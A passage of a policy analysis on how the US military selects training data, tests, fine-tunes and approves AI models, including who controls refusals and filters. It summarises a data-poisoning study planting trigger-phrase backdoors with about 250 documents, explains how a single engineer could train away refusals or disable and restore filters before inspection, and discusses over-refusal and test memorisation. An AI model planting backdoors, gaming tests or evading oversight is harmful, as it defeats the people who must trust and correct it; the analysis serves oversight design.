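**Choosing military training data.** The Navy command must decide which maintenance records may leave its files, because that decision controls what happens to government information, some of which may be secret. A contractor may then sort the records, remove duplicates and propose which to use. There is no useful legal guidance on the step in between, choosing the examples that show the model what a good answer looks like. For engine repairs, this choice is mostly technical and can be settled by consulting a manual. For an assistant that advises on when a strike is proportionate, choosing the examples would mean interpreting the law of war, which looks much more like determining policy.

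Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a vendor may help draft the specification of what a model should refuse to do, but an official must approve it. The draft clause requiring "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI was a specification of this kind. A few pages can't cover every case among the millions of requests a model receives. If the specification requires the model to refuse unlawful orders, someone has to write examples of unlawful orders, and a vendor's engineer who does so without review is deciding how regulations apply. But a developer that trains general refusals into a product it sells to everyone is designing its own product, and no government function is involved until the Department asks for something different.

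A contractor may run a fine-tuning job. Starting the training run, watching for errors and adjusting the settings are skilled technical work, comparable to writing software for a ship, and neither test reserves it for officials. Government personnel may also do it. The doctrine concerns who decides, so it would allow one engineer to have the rights to both train and install a model, provided that an official had approved the result. Any requirement to separate those duties has to come from security rules.

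**Approving a release.** The reserved list includes accepting or rejecting a contractor's product and, in effect, accepting the security risk, so a government official must make both decisions for a new model. The lists do not specify what counts as a new product. If the command bought a service and accepted it in March, the vendor can argue that a new set of weights in June is maintenance of something the government has already accepted. That argument would be reasonable for a word processor, but new weights may change every answer a model gives.

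| Act | Officials must | A contractor may | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing military training data | Decide which records to release | Sort, clean and propose examples | Who picks the examples that embody a judgment |
| Specifying refusals | Approve the requirement | Help draft it | Who interprets it, case by case |
| Running a fine-tuning job | Nothing specific | Do all of it | How much review makes oversight meaningful |
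| Approving a release | Accept the product and its security risk | Test and recommend | Whether an update needs a new acceptance |

### The authorizing official

NIST's guide to its risk management framework (Special Publication 800-37, 2018) gives the authorizing official inherent government authority and limits the role to government personnel. The role also meets both tests for inherently governmental work, because whoever signs accepts possible harm on the government's behalf and usually has a real choice between approving the system, approving it with conditions and rejecting it. Contractors may assess the controls, assemble the evidence and draft the recommendation. The official may also appoint a representative to handle nearly everything else, but NIST does not allow anyone else to make the decision or sign it.

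Under the rule, at least one public servant must take part in any authorized release, on paper at least. This official decides whether running the system would expose the Department's information and operations to more risk than she should accept. She would ask who can access the weights, whether the logs record changes, and where the sailors' questions go. She can refuse a system whose vendor lets any engineer install an update.

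Whether the assistant recommends the right pump or refuses too often is a separate question from whether it is secure. The questions overlap when somebody has tampered with the model, because unauthorized alteration is a security failure. Even then, the official's evidence normally concerns who could have altered the weights. She would have little reason to object to a biased model that an authorized engineer built through the approved process.

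In an ordinary purchase, whoever accepts the product for the government judges the model's answers. This is usually a contracting officer or a representative relying on the command's technical staff. The commander who uses the model also has a say. Neither the FAR's lists nor the authorization rules name an official who must vouch for a model's behavior the way the authorizing official vouches for its security.

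### Firms that write the test and take it

Rules on organisational conflicts of interest address the narrower risk that a company's other interests will bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. Lawyers usually sort these conflicts into three kinds. A firm may write the ground rules for a purchase it hopes to win, have to evaluate its own product, or see confidential information that its rivals cannot. The usual remedies are to bar the firm from competing for the later purchase, give the evaluation to someone else, or separate the staff who have the information from those preparing the bid.

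The 2025 agreements have parallels to all three kinds: the developers advise the Department on its AI strategy, OpenAI tests its own mission models, and the companies have access to plans and benchmark datasets that a smaller competitor might never see.

None of this necessarily breaks a rule, because the FAR's conflict provisions apply to these agreements only if the parties write them in. The FAR has also long made an exception for development work, on the grounds that the government naturally hires the most advanced firms to develop something new, that such firms will design around what they already know, and that their resulting advantage is unavoidable and therefore not unfair. The exception makes sense, because a ban on advice from frontier developers would leave officials writing requirements for a technology that few of them have built. It lets the developer help shape the requirement,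 but it does not justify letting the same developer judge the result. Another firm or a government laboratory can do that at modest cost.

Congress tried to tighten the rules in 2022 by passing the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, and in January 2025 the FAR Council proposed regulations to carry it out. The later overhaul of the FAR did not adopt them. The Council said it would take them up in a different rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*.

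### Future Combat Systems

The Army has tried giving a contractor much of the government's role in a large technical program. In 2002 it chose Boeing, working with the technology firm SAIC, as lead systems integrator for Future Combat Systems, a planned family of crewed vehicles, robots, drones and sensors connected by a single network. In addition to an ordinary prime contractor's job of building what the government has specified, the lead systems integrator helped the Army turn its aims into requirements, choose the subcontractors and weigh one system against another. The Army chose this arrangement because it wanted speed and flexibility and doubted that its own workforce could manage so many connected projects.

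The program began under an other transaction agreement. Senator John McCain and others objected that a development effort worth billions of dollars lacked the usual protections for taxpayers. In 2005 the Army agreed to move to a conventional contract, with the standard rules on honest pricing, cost accounting and procurement integrity, but Boeing kept its central position.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the Army's partner-like relationship with Boeing in *Role of Lead Systems Integrator on Future Combat Systems Program Poses Oversight Challenges* (2007). GAO saw some advantages, since the two could adjust quickly when priorities changed, but warned that the more closely the Army worked with Boeing, the harder it would be to oversee the company independently. The contract required Boeing to make its best efforts, not to deliver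 a working system, and the Army would have paid most of the costs and fees before the crucial demonstrations of whether the design worked. GAO therefore wanted the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which was outside the partnership, to play a stronger role in oversight. Defense Secretary Robert Gates moved to cancel the program's vehicles in 2009, and the program ended that year after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion.

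The integrator does not deserve all the blame for this. The Army had counted on technologies that were not ready, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan changed its idea of how much armour a vehicle needed. But the case does show that a customer can keep the formal right to approve every decision and still lose much of its ability to judge what it is approving.

Congress restricted such arrangements while the program was still running. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2007 barred lead systems integrators, with some exceptions, from having a direct financial interest in the individual systems they oversaw. Starting in October 2010, the act for fiscal 2008 barred the Department from giving the role on a major system to a company that had not already been performing it. Once a system had passed its first limited production run, the act required a written finding that the Department could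 not practicably do without an integrator, even if the company already held the role. Congress also told the Department to build an acquisition workforce able to do the reserved work itself. The DoD memorandum of February 2026 still refers planners to the policy on lead systems integrators.

These limits probably do not cover the AI agreements. They apply to major systems, a category that depends on cost, and the Department committed little money to OpenAI at award. The statute also defines a lead systems integrator partly as a prime contractor that is not expected to do a substantial share of the work itself, but OpenAI trains its own model. Palantir, as an integrator, is closer to Boeing's position, but it also writes the Maven software, which alone may put it outside the definition.

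## Choosing training data and test data

An official who accepts a new model relies on test results, and those results mean little if the people who trained the model already knew the questions. For the Navy's maintenance assistant, the developer gathers general text for pre-training, and the command and its contractors pick maintenance records for fine-tuning. Someone also has to write the test set, which consists of the questions and reference answers used to judge whether the model is good enough. The published contract passages do not settle who should write it.

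### The developer's general text

The command has almost no say over the pre-training data, which comes largely from the public web and contains far too much text for anyone to read. By a common rule of thumb, a developer needs about 20 tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one) for each weight, or number, in the model. A model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 260 billion tokens.

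The command cannot normally inspect the text either. Business Law Today explains that developers often keep their training data secret to protect their business. The Department's August 2025 guide on intellectual property tells program staff to plan how they will secure rights to training data, but this is realistic mainly for data the program supplies or pays for. In practice the command chooses among finished models and relies mainly on testing to learn how the general text has affected them.

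### How examples change a model

The command has much more influence over the fine-tuning data. But once it releases the records, its contractors may discard some, rewrite others and draft the model answers. Each of these steps can change how the assistant behaves without any change to the code.

During fine-tuning, the training program gives the model a fault report and measures the probability the model assigns to the example's answer. It then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this for every example. Suppose 60 percent of the pump examples recommend a pump from manufacturer A and 40 percent recommend one from manufacturer B, and nothing in the fault reports explains the difference. The model fits the examples best if it gives A a probability of 0.6. Many applications select the most probable answer, so the assistant may recommend A every time, even though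 40 percent of the examples recommended B.

The tilt may have an innocent cause, such as a Navy supply contract with A in the years that the records cover. But an engineer who wanted to favour A could produce the same result by deleting some of B's repairs. If a contractor removes every record in which an engineer advised stopping and calling a specialist, because those records look incomplete, the assistant will probably learn to give that advice less often. Neither deletion changes the training program, so a review has to cover the examples as well.

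### Training on classified records

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Department was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a copy of the model would be trained in a data center accredited for classified government projects. The Department would still own the data, though company staff with the right clearance might see it in rare cases. The report describes a plan, not a working program, and relies on a defense official who spoke on background and two people familiar with such operations. The Department did not comment.

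The Department planned to evaluate models trained on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, before using classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Earlier contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data.

Commercial models had already been answering questions about classified material, but training on it adds a security risk. A model that reads a secret report during a conversation does not keep it in its weights, and the system can check whether the user has permission to open the report. Training may put some of the report's content into the weights, where nobody can set permissions for individual facts. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem in the MIT Technology Review report. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly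 plans to train AI models on classified military data* summarises his warning that a model shared by the whole Department could reveal information to personnel without the clearance for it.

Training separate versions of a model for groups with different access would limit leaks, but it would also leave fewer people able to check each version. A command might have only a handful of staff who understand the subject and hold the necessary clearance. If the vendor's few cleared engineers also prepare the examples, an independent reviewer becomes hard to find.

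### Who owns the data and the trained model

Ownership of a model trained on the Department's records depends on the agreement and, for ordinary contracts, on procurement rules written for other kinds of technology. The Department's ownership of the records does not by itself decide who owns the model. Neither The Decoder nor Engadget identifies the model's owner.

Under those rules, the government's rights in software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. The current definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which took effect on February 1, 2026. If the government paid for everything, it normally gets unlimited rights and may use, change or publish the software as it likes. If both sides paid, it usually gets government purpose rights, which let it do anything with the software inside the government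 and let other companies work on it for government purposes, but not for commercial ones. If the company paid for everything, the government usually gets restricted rights, which begin with the right to run the program on one computer at a time. For commercial software, the Department generally takes the company's standard licence.

A frontier developer pays to build its own base model and sells it as a commercial product, so the rules give the Department few rights in it beyond the licence. Rights in the fine-tuned version are less clear, because the Department may have paid for the tuning, and its rules say that officials should decide who paid "at the lowest practicable level". If fine-tuning produces a separate file of adjustments, that file could count as government-funded while the base model remains the company's, but the file is useless without the base model. If fine-tuning changes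 all the weights, there is no obvious line between the parts that each side paid for. The vendor can also argue that the result is still commercial software, because the definition includes products that need "only minor modification" to meet a contract's requirements.

It is unclear whether weights count as software under these rules. The definition of software covers programs, algorithms, formulae and related material, but excludes databases. Weights are numbers produced by a training program, and one could argue that they are or are not software. The National Law Review lists the ownership of fine-tuned weights among the unsettled questions in defense contracting and notes that the standard data-rights clauses were not designed for AI. OpenAI's 2025 award is an other transaction agreement, so these rules do not apply to it.

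The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covers "custom developments". According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the government would own a model fine-tuned for it under the draft. The contractor would keep its base model and receive only a limited, revocable licence to use the government's data and the tuned version while it did the work.

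GSA released a revised draft of the clause on June 17, 2026. According to the procurement news service PubKGroup, the draft still gives the government ownership of its data and of custom developments, and it forbids contractors to train models on government data for their own purposes. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the revision also protects "Background Data", material the contractor had before the contract. The clause would apply only to GSA contracts in which a large language model processes government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. It would not govern the Department's own agreements with frontier developers, though the Department could copy it.

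The Department's 2025 guide mentions retraining nine times in fifteen pages, according to Business Law Today, and calls for programs to plan for rights to weights as well as data. The Department has neglected such rights before. GAO reported in 2006 that the Air Force lacked the technical data rights it needed to build up its own maintenance work on the C-17 transport aircraft, and that some subcontractors had declined to provide the data.

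The cleaned examples may be more useful to the Navy command than the tuned weights. The lawyers Evans and Conroy argue that rights in good datasets can let the government develop its own models without access to another model's source code. The command can also reuse the examples if it changes suppliers. When the Department moved its classified work off Claude, a command that had its own examples could have used them to tune the replacement, but if its contractor had kept them, it would have had to start again or negotiate for them.

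### How few bad documents suffice

Owning a dataset does not protect it from tampering. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). They tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents. If the share mattered, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would need to plant far more text.

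Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers hoped to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does, which in this case was writing gibberish. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings.

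Attacks using 100 poisoned documents did not work, but attacks using 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave it no noticeable protection.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the Navy's case. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through the company's public service. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests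 without the trigger and usually ignored phrases that resembled it. They also did about as well as clean models on standard benchmarks, so a buyer who ran only those benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect them.

These results are limited because the largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch is much smaller than a frontier model, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Steering targeting advice in particular circumstances might take many more examples. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The defender also has an advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then search the data and probe the model.

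The risk to a military model depends partly on where someone inserts poisoned data. An outsider can publish web pages but can't be sure that a developer will collect them or that the backdoor will survive. Somebody who prepares a fine-tuning set works closer to the finished model and knows that the examples will be used. The researchers note that developers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, but that the feasibility of this has been studied less. A few hundred unusual examples among 20,000 maintenance records would be easy to miss unless somebody looked for them.

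### A test that the developer has seen

Ordinary test questions become less useful when developers see them before the test, even without an attacker. Suppose the Navy command has 400 test questions and two developers want its business. Developer A's model gives the right recommendation for 60 percent of faults it has never seen, and developer B's for 80 percent. The command has sent both companies the questions in advance to show them what it needs. The 2025 agreements allow the Department to share benchmark datasets with developers.

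Both companies include the questions in their training data, and each model memorizes 360 of the answers. On the other 40 questions, where each model has to rely on its ability, A's model gets 24 right and B's gets 32.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions the developers have seen | 384 right (96%) | 392 right (98%) | 8 questions |
| 400 new questions | About 240 right (60%) | About 320 right (80%) | About 80 questions |

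The command would conclude that both models are excellent and probably buy the cheaper one. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the test, and its real ability is *a*, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. When *m* is 0.9, only a tenth of any real difference between two models appears in their scores. An eight-question gap could also be largely luck.

A model's test score can be too high even if neither company cheats. A shared file can end up in a training set by mistake. Even if the developer never trains on the test questions, it may build 20 versions of the model and deliver the one that scores best. If all 20 had a true ability of 70 percent and their errors were independent, the best score would still be about four points too high by chance.

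Asking users which model they prefer avoids this problem, but while users can easily judge speed, an analyst who likes an answer may not know whether it is correct. Vincent reported that when Emil Michael compared models at a media roundtable in September 2026, he said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. The Department may well have test results that it has not published.

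### Keeping a hidden test set

Government personnel can fix this by writing or selecting some test questions and keeping them from everybody who trains the model. The command would still give the developer a realistic training set and a practice test in the same format, but it would hold back a second test for deciding whether to buy or release the model.

The command has to set aside the hidden test questions before it releases any records. It should divide the records by ship or by date, not at random. If a ship reported the same failing pump five times, a random split could put four of the reports in the training data and the fifth in the test, and the model could answer from memory. Two Navy engineers would write and check each reference answer. The developer may not change a version after delivering it, and government staff run the test themselves.

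Government personnel also have to run the hidden test somewhere that the developer cannot read the questions. If the model runs on the developer's servers, every question passes through them and may stay in the logs. The command could run the test on a separate host with logs that the developer cannot open, or use each question only once. It should also report little more than an overall score and results for a few broad categories, because a developer that receives detailed results after every attempt can gradually fit its model to the hidden test.

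This arrangement takes a lot of expert time. At an hour per question, 400 questions take ten working weeks, and the engineers who can write them are the ones the command most needs for other work. Questions stop being useful when equipment changes or details leak, so experts have to keep writing new ones. Records in the test set cannot also be used to train the model, which matters most for rare faults with only a few examples. For classified subjects, the question writers also need clearances.

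Secrecy also prevents developers from pointing out wrong reference answers, and a developer may lose a sale because of such a mistake. The command can reduce this problem by retiring part of the test each year and showing the retired questions to the companies, which can then dispute the scoring and learn from their errors.

A hidden test with enough questions where B's pump is the better choice would probably reveal that the assistant favours A's pumps. It probably would not reveal a backdoor, because the test writers do not know the trigger. To guard against backdoors, the command needs a complete copy of the training examples and somebody to search it for odd phrases, repeated answers and records that match nothing in the Navy's files. The developer should not do that search alone, because one of its staff may have planted the backdoor.

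### Who can act alone

Under common arrangements, one person can change a model's behaviour by altering its training data. That person may be a data engineer at the developer who can edit the fine-tuning set after the customer has approved it, an integrator's employee who cleans the records, or a Navy data scientist who assembles the examples without review. None of them needs permission to install the model, even if the developer and the command have carefully separated training from installation, because the approved process will train the model on the altered data and release the result.

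The command can raise that number to two with little extra work. A second person reviews the final examples and records a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The person who starts the training run then confirms that the code still matches. This guards against later edits, but the reviewer may still miss a bad example that was already there.

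The hidden test creates a similar opportunity for abuse within the government. An official who alone holds the questions and reports the scores could pass the questions to a favoured company, or write a test suited to whatever her commander wants to buy. Two officials should therefore hold the test together, and the command should keep every answer the model gives so that someone else can regrade it. Neither official should also choose the training records, because someone with both jobs could make a poor model look good without the vendor's help.

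## Fine-tuning the model and setting what it refuses

Once the command has chosen the examples, an engineer from the developer, an integrator or the command itself runs the training. The same run that teaches the Navy's assistant about engines can also teach it to answer questions it used to refuse. The Department cares about this because commercial models refuse a good deal of military work. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

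### Trained refusals and filters

A model may decline a request because of its training, or a safety filter may block it. The user often sees a similar message in both cases, but different people may control the training and the filter.

Developers train refusals by fine-tuning the model on requests paired with good responses, some of which decline to help. The model learns a general tendency to decline requests that resemble the declined examples, rather than a list of banned subjects that an engineer could edit. As a result, it also declines some legitimate requests. For example, a sailor might ask how to run a gas turbine in battle short, a setting that keeps machinery running when its automatic protections would shut it down. A warship may need the setting when losing power under fire would be worse than ruining an engine. But the question looks like a request to disable a safety device,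 so the model may refuse.

A filter usually relies on a classifier that scores the request or the answer, for example on the likelihood that it concerns sabotage. The software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. An engineer can change the threshold in minutes, for all users or for one group, and change it back just as quickly. Trained refusals are stored in the model's weights, so a copy of the model on another server keeps them but does not include the filter.

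Loosening one control often exposes refusals by another. Suppose the command puts 200 legitimate questions about emergency operation to the assistant. The filter blocks 30 and the model refuses 10 of the rest, so the refusal rate is 40 out of 200, or 20 percent. The developer then loosens the filter so that all 30 blocked questions reach the model, which refuses 18 of them. The refusal rate falls only to 14 percent. Rewriting the system prompt may help with some of the remaining 28, but further training on similar questions paired with good answers is more reliable.

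That rate covers only questions the assistant should answer, so the command also needs a set of requests the assistant should refuse, such as 50 requests to falsify an inspection record. If the old version complied with 2 of the 50 and the newly tuned version complies with 15, the tuning has made the assistant worse at refusing, which the first rate does not measure.

### Three arrangements for the tuning

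The command does the least work when the developer tunes its own closed model. The command describes what it wants, often with the developer's help, and an official approves the description. The command then hands over its examples. The developer's engineers read them, write more to cover cases the description left vague, and tune the model on computers the developer controls. They test the result before the command does. The command can test the finished model with its own questions, but it cannot access the weights or, unless the agreement provides for it, see the examples the developer added. OpenAI was offering custom models for national security on "a limited basis" in June 2025, according to The American Bazaar (2025). Its "mission models" appear to continue that offer.

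Inspection is the weak point in this process. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Department can get the data needed to examine proprietary systems properly. It also reports that the Department has sharply cut its own testing of major weapons systems. As a result, the developer may be the only party with both the access and the staff to examine a tuned model closely.

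Military users can also tune a model through a service that the developer runs. For example, a data scientist at a Navy command uploads training examples, chooses a few settings and starts the job. The developer's software trains a private version of the model and returns a name that the command's application uses to call it. The command writes the specification and judges the result, and the developer's engineers don't have to take part in each job. The examples still pass through the developer's system, so its staff may be able to read them unless the host's access rules prevent it.

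A developer that offers a tuning service will normally screen the uploaded examples and test the tuned model for harmful behaviour. The screening is an independent but imperfect check on the command. Researchers planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public tuning service, without holding the weights. OpenAI lists its API in Amazon's government cloud as meeting Level 5, but access to a model through an API does not by itself include permission to tune it.

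In the remaining arrangement, government personnel or an integrator hold the weights. They might start with an open model, perhaps from Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making open-source AI. One office can write the specification, prepare the examples, run the fine-tuning and test the result. The original developer takes no part and learns nothing about the work. The office can train away the model's refusals and decide whether to install a filter.

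Whoever holds the weights can inspect the model more thoroughly than an outside customer can. They can rerun the training, compare versions and test the model without a vendor recording their questions. But the office has to assign the inspection to someone who did not tune the model, and a small team may have nobody to spare. If an integrator does the tuning, the command may see as little as it would with a closed model, unless it has secured rights to the training examples and the tuned weights. With those rights, it could hire a second firm to check the integrator's work.

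### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The best-documented dispute over refusals concerns the definition of OpenAI's "mission models" as having "minimal refusal rates". The definition appears in the list of things OpenAI must deliver in P00003, a version of the 2025 agreement. A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. The government blacked out the matching text in the February 27 version.

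OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the Department had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final agreement does not include it. Jacob Bliss, a Department spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

The Justice Department attorney representing the Department gave conflicting accounts of whether the document was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. The attorney first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, told it to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft, though he was unsure what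 it was. He promised an explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the attorney said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a firm date. The correct version does not appear to have become public since.

The February 6 signature is weaker evidence than it first looks, because it indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with a particular number, and the dispute is about which text had that number. OpenAI's denial is specific and covers every contract it has signed, while Bliss's covers only active contracts. The government could settle the matter by releasing one legible page. OpenAI's account does confirm, though, that the Department asked for models that rarely refuse.

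What the Department meant by the request is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used." She may be right, but a refusal rate depends on which requests are counted. Any customer would want a minimal rate on the 200 legitimate engine questions, while a minimal rate on everything users type, including requests to falsify inspections, would mean the model had almost no limits. According to The Intercept, the paperwork does not describe the requests the Department wanted OpenAI's models to stop refusing. Unless the parties agree on test sets and a target for each, whoever chooses the questions also decides what the clause requires, and the agreement makes testing one of OpenAI's tasks.

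### OpenAI's account of its February agreement

OpenAI described the classified agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published on February 28 and added to on March 2. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. It runs and updates the classifiers, which it says let it verify independently that nobody crosses its three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It serves the models only from the cloud, and cleared safety researchers help improve the system. OpenAI could end the contract if the Department broke the terms.

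OpenAI claims the final say over filters but makes a weaker promise about training, saying only that it is not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. A mission model could have had safety training and still answer the battle short question and almost never refuse a lawful request, so OpenAI's account and the disputed clause could both accurately describe the same model. OpenAI also says it will not remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, which leaves it to decide which safeguards are key.

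The contract language that OpenAI quotes in the post mainly sets out what the Department may use the system for, and none of it mentions the safety stack. The phrase "full discretion" comes from the company's own description. The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only snippets, so outsiders could not verify its claims. OpenAI also presented the new surveillance wording on March 2 as an addition to the agreement, while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported at about the same time that nobody had formally signed it.

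Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's limits as resting partly on technical systems that the company still planned to build. That was reasonable in February, when OpenAI had not yet deployed anything on a classified network, but it means the company's post partly describes what it intended to do.

Sam Altman described the deal to his staff in similar terms. At a meeting on February 27, he said the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force the company to make a model do something it had refused, according to Fortune (2026). He makes the same point in Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. His private and public statements agree, which is some evidence that he believed OpenAI had secured these terms. It is much weaker evidence of what the Department would do if a commander needed an answer and a filter blocked it.

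Full discretion also allows OpenAI to tighten its filters. Defense officials told Axios (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026) that their dealings with Anthropic had left them worried the company might question uses of its technology at critical moments. Anthropic denied this. A developer that can change a classifier without asking can interfere more quickly than by raising an objection. It could also interfere by accident, if a badly chosen threshold blocked lawful questions in the middle of an operation. Under OpenAI's July 2026 principles, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company's role is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone." But when a company's filter blocks a request, the company has made the decision, at least until somebody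 changes the setting.

### What Google, xAI and Anthropic accepted

Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own. Google and the Department signed the agreement, which covers classified work, on April 27, 2026. The technology news site The Information reported the clause on safety settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Axios's own source confirmed that the agreement allows "all lawful use". In Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and a Google spokesperson said it amended an existing contract and gave the Department access through a programming interface. The clause on safety settings therefore rests on The Information's report, and the contract language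 is not public.

The clause's promise to adjust "settings" may be narrower than it sounds. Google's ordinary commercial interface already lets customers choose how strict some content filters are, and the clause might extend that option without obliging Google to retrain Gemini. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, took a harsher view, writing that Google "can't veto usage". Google's spokesperson said the company still held that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This doesn't contradict Turner, because a company can hold a position without having the power to enforce it.

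If The Information is right, OpenAI could decline the Navy's request to loosen a filter, while Google would have to supply an engineer to do it. The engineer could warn the command about the consequences, but Google would already have consented.

Less is known about xAI. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" clause and removed some model-level restrictions, while OpenAI offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. "Model-level" suggests a change to training, though a reporter might also use it for filters. Altman's warning that xAI could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want" is poor evidence of xAI's terms because it comes from a competitor.

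Anthropic's dispute with the Department was over the bans Anthropic wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company did not oppose lowering refusals in general. When it announced its Claude Gov models for national security customers in June 2025, it said they refused less often when working with classified material. OpenAI says other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies, but it does not name them in that passage.

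These differences matter less when users can switch between models. If ChatGPT declines a sailor's question on GenAI.mil, the sailor can ask Gemini or Grok. OpenAI can limit its own model through its safety stack, but the answers available to the sailor depend largely on the least restrictive developer on the platform.

### One request, from the command to the live model

Suppose a developer tunes an assistant for the Navy, and the chief engineer of a destroyer reports that it will not discuss battle short. The command's engineers collect the refused questions and decide which ones the assistant should answer. An official must then approve the change to the requirement. This is the first step that needs a second person's agreement, although the engineers and the official all work for the Department.

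The request then goes to the developer, whose staff check the logs to see whether a filter or the model caused each refusal. If a filter did, the developer has to agree to loosen it under terms like those OpenAI describes. This is the first point at which a second organisation has a say. Once the developer agrees, one of its engineers can change the filter's threshold within minutes. Because the model's weights have not changed, it may not occur to anyone to tell the authorizing official.

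Refusals that come from training take longer to change. The command must release examples, and the developer must accept the job. The developer's engineers then train a new version and run both sets of test questions, after which the command tries its hidden questions. Before the host installs the new version, an official has to accept the product and the authorizing official has to accept the security risk.

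The Department's October 2026 purchasing templates may help somewhat with the developer's side of this. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, officials may ask vendors about training, safeguards and content moderation, and a vendor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output. But the notices concern answers that may break the administration's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A refusal to discuss battle short is neither untruthful nor partisan, so the command would probably have to rely on its own agreement.

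The other two arrangements remove some of these points of agreement.

| Point on the route | Developer tunes a closed model | Command tunes through a service | Government or integrator holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the model should answer | An official approves the requirement | The command decides, within the developer's rules | The office decides, with an official's approval if an integrator does the work |
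| Loosening a filter | The developer must agree, or must comply under terms like those reported for Google | Usually the developer, unless the service gives customers the setting | Whoever runs the server |
| Training the refusals out | The developer must accept the job | The examples must pass the developer's screening | Nobody outside the office |
| Putting the result into use | Officials must accept the product and its security risk | Depends on whether the approval covers later versions | Officials must accept the security risk, unless an earlier approval covers the change |

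### Changes that need nobody's consent

Where the developer runs the safety stack, one of its engineers may be able to loosen or tighten a filter alone. A careful company would require a second engineer to review every change, but OpenAI does not describe such a rule in its February post. An engineer who writes the extra training examples can also shift what the model refuses while doing only approved work. If the specification requires the model to help with lawful emergency procedures, she decides in each example which procedures count. The command would catch a mistake only if its own test questions happened to cover it.

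With a tuning service, the main risk is a military user whose account can both start a tuning job and choose which version the application calls. That user could train away the model's refusals and deploy the result to sailors the same afternoon. The only remaining obstacle is the developer's automatic screening, and training examples that look like ordinary engineering answers would probably pass it.

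An engineer who holds the weights and administers the server, whether an integrator's employee or a civil servant, has the most freedom to change what the model refuses. She can remove the trained refusals, switch off the filter and, if nobody else reviews changes to the server, restore both before the next inspection. The original developer would not see the change, and the authorizing official would learn of it only if the logs went to someone other than the engineer.

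## Holding the weights and delivering updates

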